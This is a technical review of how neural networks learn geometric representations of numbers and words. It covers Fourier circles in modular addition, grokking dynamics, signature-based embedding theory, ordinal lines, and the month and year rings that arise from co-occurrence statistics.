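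For 29 frequencies, A and b have 870 coefficients in total, fitted to each run separately. The model is therefore a compact description of a completed run, and its coefficients do not establish that one circle causes another to grow or shrink. The experiments that removed circles before training are better evidence that circles interact.

### A race inside each neuron

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains the selection one neuron at a time. Its network adds modulo 23 and has 512 hidden neurons. Each neuron has one input weight for every number and one output weight for every possible answer. It adds the input weights of x and y, sets the sum to zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by its output weights. After training on all 529 pairs, every neuron follows a single wave:

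input weight for x = α cos(ωx + φ)

output weight for answer j = β cos(ωj + ψ)

with ω = 2πk/23. The amplitudes α and β say how strong the wave is, and the phases φ and ψ say where it starts. The output phase ψ is always twice the input phase φ, give or take a full turn. To see why, suppose that the neuron squares the sum of its input weights. The square contains the wave cos(ω(x+y) + 2φ), and an output wave with phase 2φ lines up with it so that the product favours the answer x + y.

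The mathematical analysis treats each neuron as squaring its input. This is a reasonable simplification, because the trained network still gave perfect answers when the experimenters replaced its actual activation function with a square or an absolute value. With x or x³ instead, accuracy fell to about 4 percent, which is chance level for 23 answers.

Before training, each neuron contains a mixture of all 11 waves. Each wave has its own α and β, and its own misalignment D = 2φ − ψ. If all weights are small, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, and neither the neurons nor the waves within a neuron affect each other's gradients. With the full set of pairs as training data and no weight decay, each wave then obeys, approximately,

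dα/dt = 2p αβ cos D

dβ/dt = p α² cos D

dD/dt = −p (4β + α²/β) sin D

where p is the modulus. (The main text prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but the appendix has the plus sign that the derivation requires.) The third equation turns D towards zero. The first two make the wave grow when D is below 90 degrees and shrink when it is above.

Take one neuron with two frequencies, A and B, whose amplitudes all start at the same small value κ. A starts with a misalignment of 30 degrees and B with 90. Solving the equations numerically, with time in units of 1/(pκ) and β in units of κ, gives:

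| Time | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β of A | 1 | 1.29 | 2.20 | 3.74 | 14.1 |
| Misalignment of A | 30° | 9.5° | 1.5° | 0.3° | 0.0° |
| β of B | 1 | 1.11 | 1.54 | 2.06 | 3.3 |
| Misalignment of B | 90° | 39° | 10° | 3.7° | 0.8° |

B starts slowly because cos 90° is zero, so it has to turn before it can grow. Both waves are well aligned by time 0.5, but the gap keeps widening. At time 0.63, A has passed 90 and B is at about 4.

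The gap widens because this growth is faster than exponential. If both waves grew exponentially at the same rate, a 10 percent lead would stay at 10 percent. But once a wave is aligned, α² approaches 2β² and the second equation becomes dβ/dt ≈ 2pβ², so a wave that is twice as strong grows four times as fast. Suppose A and B both start at 30 degrees, but A's amplitudes are 10 percent larger. When A's β reaches 100 times B's starting value, B's β has reached only 8 times that value.

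The paper calls this a lottery ticket mechanism because the waves' random starting amplitudes and misalignments largely determine which one wins. It proves that if all waves in a neuron start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. When amplitudes differ, simulations show that a larger amplitude and a smaller misalignment both help, but there is no simple rule for weighing one against the other.

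In these equations each wave grows independently and the winner is the one that grows faster, so the word "competition" can mislead. Ding and colleagues' linear model, by contrast, has terms through which one circle affects another. The two accounts are compatible because the waves are independent only while the network's outputs are small. In the equations A would become infinite at time 0.635, but in a real network its growth changes the answer probabilities well before that, and the waves begin to influence each other through the loss.

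### How the neurons together cover the phases

A single neuron is a poor adder even after its phases have aligned. With squaring, its contribution to the score of answer j is proportional to

cos²(ω(x−y)/2) · [cos(ω(x+y−j)) + 2cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x+y+j) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets peaks at the right answer. The other two are errors that depend on the neuron's phase φ. When many neurons share a frequency and their phases are spread evenly around the circle, these errors cancel in the sum, leaving only the first term.

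This happens without any coordination between neurons. Their phases start out random, each neuron aligns its output phase with its own input phase, and in the limit of very many neurons the input phases remain evenly spread. Each neuron also in effect draws its frequency at random, independently of the others, so with 512 neurons, each of the 11 frequencies gets about 47 on average.

The factor in front of the brackets causes one error that does not cancel. The scores summed over all frequencies have a peak at x + y and two half-sized peaks at 2x and 2y. For 3 + 4 modulo 23, in suitable units, the right answer 7 scores 10.5, the answers 6 and 8 score 4.75, and all others score −1. The network still answers correctly, and larger weights increase the probability it assigns to the right answer.

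This account explains why each neuron has one frequency, but not why a network would have only a few. All 11 frequencies remain in use here, and the paper's calculations suggest that this is an advantage. With 128 neurons of fixed strength, a network restricted to four frequencies had an average loss of about 0.03, compared with 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ for one with all 11. In the networks that Ding and colleagues trained, by contrast, all neurons use the same embedding, and weight decay penalizes every circle in it. This penalty may limit the number of circles, since stronger weight decay left fewer of them.

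### The race and the grokking timeline

To study grokking, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* trained the same network on 75 percent of the pairs with a weight decay of 2. It divides training into three stages.

In the first stage, which lasts about 2,200 steps, the network memorizes the training pairs. The waves in a neuron grow at different speeds, so one frequency already leads, but enough of the others remain to fit individual pairs. The network has not generalized, although test accuracy reaches about 70 percent. It adds the input weights of x and y, so it cannot distinguish 3 + 4 from 4 + 3, and it gets a test pair right only if the reversed pair was in the training set.

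The network memorizes the training pairs in two stages. By step 1,000 it has learned the pairs whose reversed versions are also in the training set, while its accuracy on the other training pairs has dropped to zero. It learns those afterwards.

In the second stage, which lasts until about step 10,000, the leading wave in each neuron keeps growing and weight decay removes the others. Test loss falls sharply. In the third stage, the training loss is so small that weight decay dominates, and test accuracy rises slowly to 100 percent.

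The overall size of the weights still grows in the second stage and declines only in the third. In the modulo-113 transformer, the sum of squared weights was already falling while the circles formed. Circles can therefore form while the weights are still growing. Doshi and colleagues also found separate neurons that memorized wrong labels, whereas here the leading wave and the memorizing remainder share the same neurons.

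### Smaller weights at zero loss

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) examines what moves a network's weights after it has memorized its training data. Its simplest model has two weights, ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and one training example, 1 + 1 = 2. Starting from weights of −1 and 1, training first reaches roughly (0, 2), which fits the example but ignores the first number. The weights then move along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 until they are close to (1, 1), where the model adds any two numbers correctly. During this second stage, the loss stays at about zero while the sum of squared weights falls from 4 to 2.

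The line in this example is a zero-loss set, the set of all weights that fit the training data exactly. Musat proves that a network that has memorized its data stays close to this set and moves along it in the direction that shrinks the weights fastest. The proof assumes squared-error loss and applies in the limit of very small learning rates and weight decay. Near the set, the loss falls fastest in a direction that leads almost straight back to the set, so only weight decay can move the network along it. In small networks that learned modular addition, the actual updates matched the predicted direction best during the delayed generalization.

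For a two-layer network, Musat simplifies further by assuming that the output weights are always the best ones for the current embeddings. The embeddings then move so as to reduce

R = λ‖W₁‖² + λ Tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y)

where λ is the strength of weight decay, W₁ contains the embeddings, H the hidden neurons' outputs on the training pairs and Y the correct answers. The first term is the squared size of the embeddings. The second is the squared size of the smallest output weights that still fit every training pair. The embeddings thus rearrange themselves until small output weights are enough.

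Musat simulated this movement for addition modulo 37, with 512 hidden neurons and 70 percent of the pairs as training data. The simulated network fitted the training data exactly from the first step. Its accuracy on the other pairs was no better than chance for 500 steps and reached 100 percent after about 2,000. Circles emerged even though the formula contains no waves. The cosine and sine vectors of each frequency became equally long, which made the circles round, and the circles became equal in size. Their planes became perpendicular to each other, and different circles came to use different hidden neurons. Each embedding entry in this network is a neuron's input weight, so this separation amounts to the neuron-level sparsity of the race account.

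The equal sizes are unexpected because the race equations tend to produce unequal ones. With squaring neurons, a few that start well aligned outgrow the rest, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports that this makes training unstable in practice. In the same paper, ordinary neurons ended with similar amplitudes. Norm minimization may explain this, because for a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when the parts are equal. This is also why (1, 1) has a smaller norm than (0, 2) in the two-weight example.

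Musat's proof does not cover cross-entropy loss, which never reaches exactly zero, so there is no zero-loss set to move along. The proof also implies that without weight decay, a network stops changing once it fits the training data perfectly. Yet Doshi and colleagues trained an MLP without weight decay, and it developed periodic neurons. Either these neurons formed while the network was still fitting its data, or they depended on the finite size of the training steps, which the theory leaves out.

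### Deriving the waves from the data

The race account describes the weights as a sum of waves from the outset. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* objects that this assumes waves are the right description for modular addition, when it should explain why they are. It starts instead from statistics of the training data.

The paper calls its central statistic a joint probability signature. The signature for x gives the probability of each pair of second number y and answer z when the first number is x. For addition modulo P, every y has probability 1/P and the answer must be x + y. If the signature is written as a matrix with a row for each y and a column for each z, it is a shift by x places, divided by P.

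These shifts enter the gradient directly. Consider a neuron with input weights u(x) for the first number, v(y) for the second, and output weights w(z). While the weights are small, the main terms are

du(x)/dt ≈ c [(1/P) Σ v(y) w(x+y) − v̄w̄] − λu(x)

where the sum runs over all y, the bars denote averages, and c is a constant. The neuron's weight for x grows if v(y) and w(x+y) tend to be large together, in other words if v resembles w shifted by x places.

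Waves come in because shifting a wave only changes its phase. In complex notation, the shift multiplies the wave by a constant. The waves of the Fourier transform are thus eigenvectors of every shift matrix at once. Writing u, v and w in terms of them separates the gradient into one small system for each frequency:

dû/dt ≈ C ŵv̂* − λû

dv̂/dt ≈ C ŵû* − λv̂

dŵ/dt ≈ C ûv̂ − λŵ

Here û, v̂ and ŵ are complex numbers that give the amplitude and phase of one frequency, C is a constant, and the star reverses the sign of the phase. If the neuron uses the same weights for both input numbers and λ is zero, these become the race equations, up to constants. The objection therefore applies more to the explanation than to the predictions.

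The derivation does clarify two further points. First, knowing only one of the two numbers says nothing about their sum, so the linear part of the activation function drops out of the main terms and learning depends on the curved, second-order part. As this suggests, networks with a linear or tanh activation generalized badly, and networks with a square generalized well. (The function tanh is curved, but it has no second-order term at zero.)

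Second, the equations show how weight decay can act as a threshold. Weight decay shrinks each wave, which also slows its later growth. The waves compete as they would without weight decay, but in a rescaled time that passes ever more slowly and never exceeds a limit proportional to 1/λ. A wave that needs more time than this to grow large never does. In the example with frequencies A and B, A needs 0.635 units of time and B needs 0.753. By the same reasoning, a weight decay that sets the limit at 0.7 would let A grow and make B fade. In a network with 2,000 neurons that learned addition modulo 113, most neurons shrank towards zero, and those that grew had weights close to a single frequency.

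A direct test of the equations used 50 neurons and addition modulo 7. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations had correctly predicted that frequency for 93 percent of them. There are only three frequencies modulo 7, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

The best argument for starting from the data is that the method also works for XOR, where the usual Fourier waves are the wrong description. XOR compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. For XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, the eigenvectors that the signatures share are patterns of positive and negative values of equal size, known as the Hadamard basis. The paper predicted that the weights would approach these patterns, and the weights of a growing number of neurons did so during training.

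The simplified gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the real one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but *Probability-Signature Dynamics* does not claim that this holds throughout training.

### Many circles first, few later

The four accounts make different assumptions and cover different parts of training:

| Account | Starting weights | Loss | Period covered | What decides the outcome |
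|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Large | Cross-entropy | Linear model: first 1,000 steps | Starting signal and its early change |
| *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* | Small | Cross-entropy | Equations: while outputs are small | Starting amplitudes and misalignment in each neuron |
| Musat | Any that fit the training data | Squared error | After memorization | Smallest total weights |
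| *Probability-Signature Dynamics* | Small | Cross-entropy | While weights are small | Starting weights, with a time limit from weight decay |

The theories predict that when starting weights are small, each neuron begins with many faint waves, one of which outgrows the others. In Ding and colleagues' networks, the circles were not faint at the start. All of them shrank at first, and the few that remained had mostly started larger or shrunk more slowly. Musat's account predicts that order increases after memorization, but not that only a few circles will be left.

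None of these networks starts from a smooth shape, because random vectors with 128 entries are nearly perpendicular to each other. Each number's vector therefore begins about equally far from all the others. A circle becomes visible when its frequency stands out from the rest, which also makes the embeddings Fourier-sparse.

A circle can contribute to the right answer while many other frequencies are still strong. In the modulo-113 transformer, the key frequencies contributed to correct answers before the Gini coefficient rose. Sparsity can also begin to rise before the network generalizes. In the modulo-23 network, the neurons' weights became much more concentrated on single frequencies during memorization, when the network still failed on every test pair whose reverse was not in the training set.

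## Number embeddings that change shape during training on small tasks

The circles described so far emerged from randomly scattered embeddings. If the starting weights are very small, the initial scatter has little effect, and the training data can shape the embeddings early on. In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) tracked number embeddings that started from very small weights. The embeddings' first shape reflected only coarse statistics of the data, and a different shape appeared later.

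Yao and colleagues' main network takes two numbers from 1 to 40 and adds their 128-dimensional embeddings. It sets negative entries of the sum to zero and multiplies the result by output weights to score the possible answers. The two tasks are ordinary addition and a modular version whose answer is (x₁ + x₂ + 1) mod 40. They trained on all 1,600 ordered pairs, so these experiments show how a network comes to fit its data but don't test whether it generalizes.

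### The signature of a number

A token's zero-order label signature is the probability of each answer given only that the input contains that token. The first-order signature also accounts for one other token. When the input has two numbers, the first-order signature is the joint signature from *Probability-Signature Dynamics* and contains the number's whole row of the addition table.

Take ordinary addition of the numbers 1 to 3, with all pairs equally likely. The zero-order signatures are:

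| Answer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature of 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Signature of 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Signature of 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The numbers 1 and 2 share two of their three possible answers, so the cosine of the angle between their signatures is 2/3. For 1 and 3 it is 1/3. The answers alone therefore determine the order of the numbers. However, the arrangement is bent. Neighbours are 0.47 apart, so 1 and 3 would be 0.94 apart on a straight line, but they are only 0.67 apart.

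In addition modulo 3, every number leads to each of the three remainders equally often, so all three numbers have the same signature, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

### Why the first shape follows the signature

Write e(a) for the embedding of the number a and u(y) for the output weights of the answer y. Training moves e(a) by an average over all pairs that contain a:

de(a)/dt ∝ average of σ′(e(a) + e(b)) · [u(y) − ū]

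Here σ′ is the slope of the activation function, applied entry by entry, and ū is the average of the output weights under the network's current prediction. While all weights are tiny, the network gives every answer about the same probability, so ū is nearly the same for every pair. If the slope is also nearly constant, the updates for different numbers differ in the average of u(y) over each number's possible answers, weighted by its zero-order signature. Numbers with similar signatures therefore receive similar updates, which are identical if the signatures match exactly.

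Information about which b went with which answer enters through the slope of the activation function. For z + z², the slope is 1 + 2z, so if the embedding entries are around 0.01, changing b alters the push by only a few percent. Yao and colleagues prove a general version for entries that start with a standard deviation of d^(−γ), where d is the number of dimensions and γ is above 1/2. As d grows, the starting influence of a signature of order m relative to the zero-order signature shrinks at least as fast as d^(−mγ). This suppression fades as the weights grow during training.

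The proof assumes an activation function that is close to linear near zero. The addition experiments use one with a kink at zero, which remains however small the weights are, so the proof does not apply to these networks. The calculation can still guide our understanding of them.

The early shapes nevertheless matched the signatures well. After 100 epochs of ordinary addition, the embeddings formed a smooth, ordered arrangement. Other tasks on the numbers 1 to 20 produced different shapes. For the absolute difference of two numbers, x and 21 − x have identical signatures, and the table of similarities between embeddings showed a matching X-shaped pattern. For multiplication, the numbers clustered by their largest odd factor, with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in one group and 3, 6 and 12 in another. This suggests that the shapes came from the answer statistics rather than a general tendency to put numbers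 in order.

In modular addition, where all signatures are identical, the embeddings at first pointed in almost the same direction. The network made no real progress on the task at this stage.

### The later shapes

By epoch 1,000, the embeddings for ordinary addition had separated into odd and even numbers, while those for modular addition had spread out into a ring in which neighbours differ by 19 (1, 20, 39, 18 and so on).

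Both are high-frequency shapes. At frequency 20, each step of 1 is half a turn, so all odd numbers fall on one side and all even numbers on the other. At frequency 19, a step of 1 is 171 degrees, so a step of 19 makes nine full turns plus 9 degrees and ends next to the starting point.

A smooth ordered curve consists mostly of low frequencies. In ordinary addition, the embeddings began with a smooth shape but later gained a component at the high-frequency end of the spectrum, so the later shape was not simply a sparser version of the first in the Fourier sense. In modular addition, the numbers were barely distinct before the ring formed, which fits neither the account that starts with a smooth shape nor the one that starts with separate pieces.

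Yao and colleagues compared the similarities between embeddings with the similarities between signatures at each checkpoint. The zero-order signature matched almost perfectly at first but much less well later, when the first-order signature matched better. This comparison is biased towards the first-order signature, because they had to compress it with a weighted sum over the other number and refitted the 40 weights at every checkpoint. Equal weights give back the zero-order signature, so the first-order signature should rarely do worse, although they did test it on pairs left out of the fit. The decline in the zero-order signature's match is therefore better evidence that the geometry changed.

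The data did not fully determine the final shape. With different random seeds, the embeddings aligned with different frequencies, much as different circles survive in different runs of the networks that add modulo a prime.

An experiment on modular addition of three numbers only partly supports the idea, implied by the name "staircase", that signatures of higher order arrive one after another. Embeddings of the numbers in the first two positions formed a compact cluster at epoch 10, a smooth curve at epoch 100 and a more complicated shape at epoch 1,000. But the matches with the first- and second-order signatures rose together and both stayed high, so the clear step is from the zero-order signature to these two. The second-order match was somewhat better late in training.

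### When the coarse statistics are useless

If the zero-order signature shapes the embeddings first, a task in which it carries no information should take longer to learn. Yao and colleagues tested this by training a network to add the numbers 1 to 20 modulo M, for various M. When M divides 20, every number leads to each remainder equally often and the signatures are identical. The network needed thousands of epochs to reach 95 percent training accuracy for M = 4, 5, 10 and 20, but typically a few hundred for the other values they tried. This is the most convincing result in the paper, because a small change in M removes the information, and learning slows at the same values of M.

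The early collapse can also slow learning. In modular addition, networks with fixed random embeddings at first learned faster than those with trainable ones, presumably because early training pushes trainable embeddings together while fixed ones stay distinct.

Another test used z^K as the activation function. According to the theory, this limits the embeddings to signatures of order K − 1 or lower, and modular addition of L numbers requires order L − 1. For L from 2 to 4, the networks failed to learn the task whenever K was smaller than L and succeeded otherwise.

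Structured embeddings do not guarantee that a network can solve its task. A network with attention but no MLP also developed them for modular addition, but it could not solve the task.

### A number line learned from neighbouring pairs

Embeddings can also form an ordered line when the answer statistics of single tokens contain almost no information about order. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) adapted a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The items have a hidden order. The learner sees comparisons only between neighbours and must then compare items that are further apart.

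With 15 items, there are 28 training comparisons, counting both directions, and 182 held-out ones. Each item between the two ends is the smaller one in half of its training comparisons and the larger in the other half. The zero-order signature therefore distinguishes only the two end items, even if we account for whether an item comes first or second in the question. The network has to learn the rest of the order from which items appear together.

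Singh trained one-layer transformers and used three measures of a number line:

- Linearity is the share of the embeddings' variance along their first principal component.
- Rank alignment is the correlation between an item's position on that component and its true rank.
- Geometric separation is the distance between two items along the component.

Training accuracy reached its ceiling almost immediately, while linearity and held-out accuracy rose together later. At the checkpoint with the highest held-out accuracy, rank alignment for 15 items was 0.96, and items further apart in rank were also further apart on the line. The network's confidence in its answers also grew with this distance, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect. As training continued, linearity and held-out accuracy both declined.

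Singh explains the line as the arrangement with the smallest weights. Suppose the network reads each item's score along one fixed direction, and each item must score at least 1 more than the one before. Any part of an embedding at right angles to this direction adds to its size without changing the score, so weight decay should remove it. For three items, the scores with the smallest sum of squares are −1, 0 and 1, with a sum of 2. The scores 0, 1 and 2 also meet the requirement, but their sum of squares is 5. The line never formed without weight decay, as this explanation predicts.

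In the trained networks, the end items lay further out than equal spacing would put them. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one neighbour. But they also have only one neighbour in the calculation, which gives equal gaps, so the stretching needs another explanation.

Singh also cautions that the theory describes the optimum, not the path training takes to it. The theory therefore doesn't explain why the line appeared late, and the line's disappearance is puzzling because weight decay still favoured the line when it broke down.

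### Parallelograms and an equation for the path

An earlier theory does describe a path, but for addition instead of comparison. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) studied a network that adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the sum to an MLP decoder, which produces the answer. They explained generalization through parallelograms in the embedding space.

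The embeddings of 5, 6, 8 and 9 form a parallelogram if E(5) + E(9) = E(6) + E(8), where E(n) is the embedding of n. In that case, a network that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 from its training data must also answer 5 + 9 correctly, because the decoder receives the same input for both.

Parallelograms also imply one another. Suppose that the training data contain 0 + 4 and 1 + 3, and also 1 + 5 and 2 + 4. A decoder that fits these sums and never gives the same output for different inputs requires

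E(0) + E(4) = E(1) + E(3) and E(1) + E(5) = E(2) + E(4).

Rearranging gives E(3) − E(0) = E(4) − E(1) = E(5) − E(2), so E(0) + E(5) = E(2) + E(3). The network can now use the answer to 0 + 5 for 2 + 3, or vice versa. Adding 0 + 2, 1 + 1 and 3 + 3 to the training data forces all six numbers onto a straight line with equal spacing, so seven of the 21 possible sums are enough to produce this arrangement.

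To describe how the embeddings move, Liu and colleagues replaced the network's real loss with an effective loss that leaves out the decoder:

dE(i)/dt = −∂ℓ/∂E(i), with ℓ = average of |E(i) + E(j) − E(m) − E(n)|² / Σ|E(k)|²

The average is over pairs of training sums with the same answer, and the embeddings are normalized first. Each pair acts like a spring that pulls E(i) + E(j) and E(m) + E(n) together. The denominator prevents the trivial solution in which all embeddings shrink to zero, and the total squared size of the embeddings stays constant.

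The movement of the embeddings splits into independent patterns that decay at different rates, much as linear networks learn one pattern at a time. Two patterns never decay, and they correspond to the position and scale of the final line. The slowest of the others determines how long the line takes to form. With too few training sums, a third pattern also never decays, and the embeddings may not form a line. For the numbers 0 to 9, the predicted threshold is about 40 percent of all sums. Trained networks showed a threshold at about the same place, and above it they formed the line faster with more data, also as predicted.

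The theory matched the timing only qualitatively, and it is too strict about shape. If the training data contains all sums, the theory's only resting state is a straight line, which rules out the odd-even split that Yao and colleagues observed. A real decoder can tolerate such a split by ignoring some dimensions or treating different inputs alike. Circles need this tolerance too. On the month circle, the embeddings of 1 and 3 add up to a vector of length 1.73, while two copies of 2 add up to a vector of length 2 in the same direction, so the decoder has to ignore the difference in length to give both sums the same answer.

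### How much depends on small starting weights

These experiments support a limited version of the claim that coarse statistics shape geometry first. The answer statistics of single tokens can arrange the embeddings early in training, but the line in Singh's task had to come from relations between items.

Yao and colleagues found a similar order of events in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 billion tokens. For the 200 most frequent tokens they examined, they compared how similar two tokens' embeddings were with how similar their likely next tokens were. The match peaked at the beginning of training, then declined to a stable level above zero.

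The paper uses the same initialization rule throughout, so it does not show what happens with larger starting weights. Under its theory, larger weights would let signatures of all orders act with similar strength from the start, and the early stage could disappear.

A transformer that Liu and colleagues trained on addition modulo 53 gives some evidence for this. They do not report making its starting weights especially small. PCA showed no structure in its 256-dimensional embeddings while it was memorizing, and a circle appeared when it generalized. The effective number of dimensions rose until that point and then fell sharply, whereas a collapse onto one direction would have lowered it early. The two networks also differ in architecture and in the share of pairs they trained on, so starting size may not be the only reason they behaved differently. Liu and colleagues did vary the starting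 size of the embeddings in their simpler network for ordinary addition, and smaller starting embeddings made it more likely to generalize without a long delay.

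## Months, weekdays and years learned from word co-occurrence

In small tasks, the statistics of the answers can arrange the number embeddings, at least early in training. A similar statistic for words in ordinary text is how often any two appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived the ring of months and a curved line of years from these counts in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Their theory describes the finished shape, and an older theory of linear networks predicts the order in which training would build its parts.

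### From counts to embeddings

Word embedding models are among the simplest language models, because they learn little more than one vector per word. The best known, word2vec, goes through a text and adjusts the vectors so that words that often appear together have a large inner product (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries) and unrelated words have a small one.

Karkada and colleagues used English Wikipedia, with 2.7 billion words of text and a vocabulary of the 25,000 most frequent words. They counted pairs of words up to 16 places apart and gave closer pairs more weight. Let P(i,j) be the share of these pairs that consist of words i and j, and P(i) the overall share of word i. If the two words were unrelated, P(i,j) would equal P(i)P(j). The normalized co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from this:

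M(i,j) = [P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)]

The entries of M lie between −2 and 2, and 0 means that two words appear together as often as they would by chance. A pair that appears together twice as often as by chance has an entry of 1/1.5 = 0.67, close to the logarithm of 2, which is 0.69. In general, M closely approximates the logarithm of P(i,j)/(P(i)P(j)) unless that ratio is extreme.

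The link to embeddings comes from an analysis that Karkada published in 2025 with Simon, Bahri and DeWeese. As Karkada and colleagues summarize it, running word2vec is approximately the same as searching by gradient descent for the embeddings whose inner products best match M. The eigenvectors of M give the solution. An eigenvector is a pattern of values over the vocabulary that M merely rescales when it multiplies the pattern, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The learned embeddings are

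W(i,m) = Φ(i,m) · √|Λ(m)|

where Φ(i,m) is the value of the m-th eigenvector at word i and Λ(m) is its eigenvalue. Each component of the embedding therefore holds one pattern, and patterns with larger eigenvalues spread the words further apart. An eigenvector together with its eigenvalue is a mode, and the size of the eigenvalue is the mode's strength.

### Why the months form a ring

Suppose the entry of M for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February have the same entry as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry. Each row of the months' part of M is then the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front, which makes this part a circulant matrix. Shifting a wave changes only its phase, as in the analysis of modular addition, so the eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are sines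 and cosines.

Suppose a co-occurrence matrix for winter, spring, summer and autumn, in that order, has an entry of 1 for each season with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season. The patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) both have an eigenvalue of 0.8, and together they place the seasons at four equally spaced points on a circle of radius 0.63. The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has an eigenvalue of 0.2. It raises winter and summer 0.22 above the plane of the circle and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount. The constant pattern has the largest eigenvalue, 2.2, but it shifts all four seasons equally, so it disappears when PCA subtracts the mean.

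The twelve months work the same way, with more waves. The strongest pair of modes completes one wave per year and places the months on a circle. The next pair completes two waves per year, and adding one of these waves as a third axis bends the circle up and down twice, into a saddle shape. Researchers had called such bends in language models ripples. In this theory, they are higher harmonics, the waves with two or more cycles per year.

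The relative size of the harmonics depends on how fast the entries fall with distance. For months, Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential curve, exp(−Δ/σ), fits well. The distance Δ between two months is 1 for half a year, and σ is the width of the curve. Because a mention of January near April may refer to this January or the next, they added up the curve over all years. Writing x for a month's position, with the year running from −1 to 1, the embedding is then proportional to

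[a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx), a₃cos(3πx), …]

with aₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)) in the limit of many equally spaced points. The strength of a harmonic is aₙ². With σ = 1, the first three strengths are in the ratio 1 to 0.27 to 0.12. For exactly twelve points, the ratio is 1 to 0.29 to 0.15, so the limit is a fair guide.

The exponential curve closely fit the real counts except on the diagonal of the matrix, where each month is paired with itself. Adding the same amount to every diagonal entry shifts all eigenvalues equally, which preserves their order but changes their ratios. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the months formed the predicted ring once the researchers left May out of the PCA, because "may" is usually a verb. When they treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 dates traced the predicted curves. The theory predicted the relative sizes of the harmonics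 better than their absolute sizes. It assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the real matrix has about as many negative as positive ones.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the test on a Wikipedia extract of only 17 million words, after separating the month May from the verb "may". A single value for each interval between months explained 87 percent of the variance in the months' co-occurrences. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart in the plane of the first harmonic and 66 degrees apart in the plane of the second. Perfect symmetry would give 30 and 60 degrees.

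Weekdays should form a ring of seven points for the same reason, provided their co-occurrence depends only on the number of days between them. Karkada and colleagues tested months, dates, years and US states but not weekdays, so this remains an inference. Gupta and colleagues found that the weekday ring in Llama-3.1-8B was unevenly spaced, so the symmetry can't be perfect in language models. One reason may be that people write about Saturday and Sunday together as the weekend.

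### Why the years form an open curve

Years do not repeat in a cycle as months and weekdays do, so the first and last years, 1700 and 2020, have neighbours on one side only. The years' part of M is therefore not circulant, even if each entry depends only on the interval between two years. Karkada and colleagues also solved this case for the exponential curve. The components are still sines and cosines, but the number of waves between the first and last year is not a whole number, so the curve the years trace does not close.

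With the years scaled to run from −1 to 1 and σ = 1, the first component follows sin(2.03x) and the second follows cos(3.29x), apart from a constant. The first is low for early years and high for late ones, but turns back slightly towards zero near each end. The second is high in the middle and low at both ends. Plotted against each other, they form an arch that runs from the first year to the last. Further components add ripples along the arch.

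The embeddings of the years 1700 to 2020 followed this shape closely, except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that their co-occurrences do not depend only on the interval between years. The kinks support the explanation because they show that the shape follows the co-occurrence counts even where the counts depart from symmetry.

Ripples also help a linear probe recover position. For a periodic scale with many points, Karkada and colleagues show that the best probe for position computes the first terms of a Fourier series for a straight line. The nth harmonic accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the variance in position, so a probe recovers 61 percent from a plain circle and 83 percent from three harmonics. If a network learned the circle first and the ripples later, the probe would improve after the circle was visible.

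They trained each such probe on 60 of the years from 1900 to 2020 and tested it on the others. Adding components reduced the test error at first, but the error peaked at 60 components, where the probe could fit all its training years exactly. A probe fitted to too few points can therefore generalize poorly even when the embeddings contain the property, as they did here.

### Months without their own co-occurrences

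The ring does not require data on how often months occur together. The abstract of Karkada and colleagues describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but in the experiment they edited the matrix instead. They set every entry between two months to 0, as if months occurred together only as often as expected by chance, and then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a ring in the right order, again with May left out of the PCA, and their inner products nearly matched the original matrix entries.

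The explanation is that many other words also have a season. "Ski" occurs more in winter and so appears more often with December than with August, while the reverse holds for "beach". Let the time of year be a hidden variable t, and suppose that word i becomes more or less common over the year according to

P(i given t) = P(i) · [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where tᵢ is the word's peak season and g describes the rise and fall around it. If two words have no other connection, averaging over the year gives

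P(i,j) = P(i)P(j) · [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K is the average product of the two seasonal curves. The symmetry that the theory had assumed for months now follows for all seasonal words. For example, let every seasonal word be 80 percent more common than average at its peak and 80 percent less common half a year later, following a cosine. Two words with the same peak then meet 1.32 times as often as by chance, and two words with opposite peaks 0.68 times as often.

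Each seasonal word contributes to the same few modes, so their strength grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The edit changes only 144 of the 625 million entries in M, too few to disturb a mode that thousands of other entries support. The embeddings also have only 1,000 dimensions, so they keep only the strongest modes and lose much of the detail that the edit introduced. In the simplest version of the theory, embeddings with as many dimensions as there are words would reproduce M exactly, including the false zeros.

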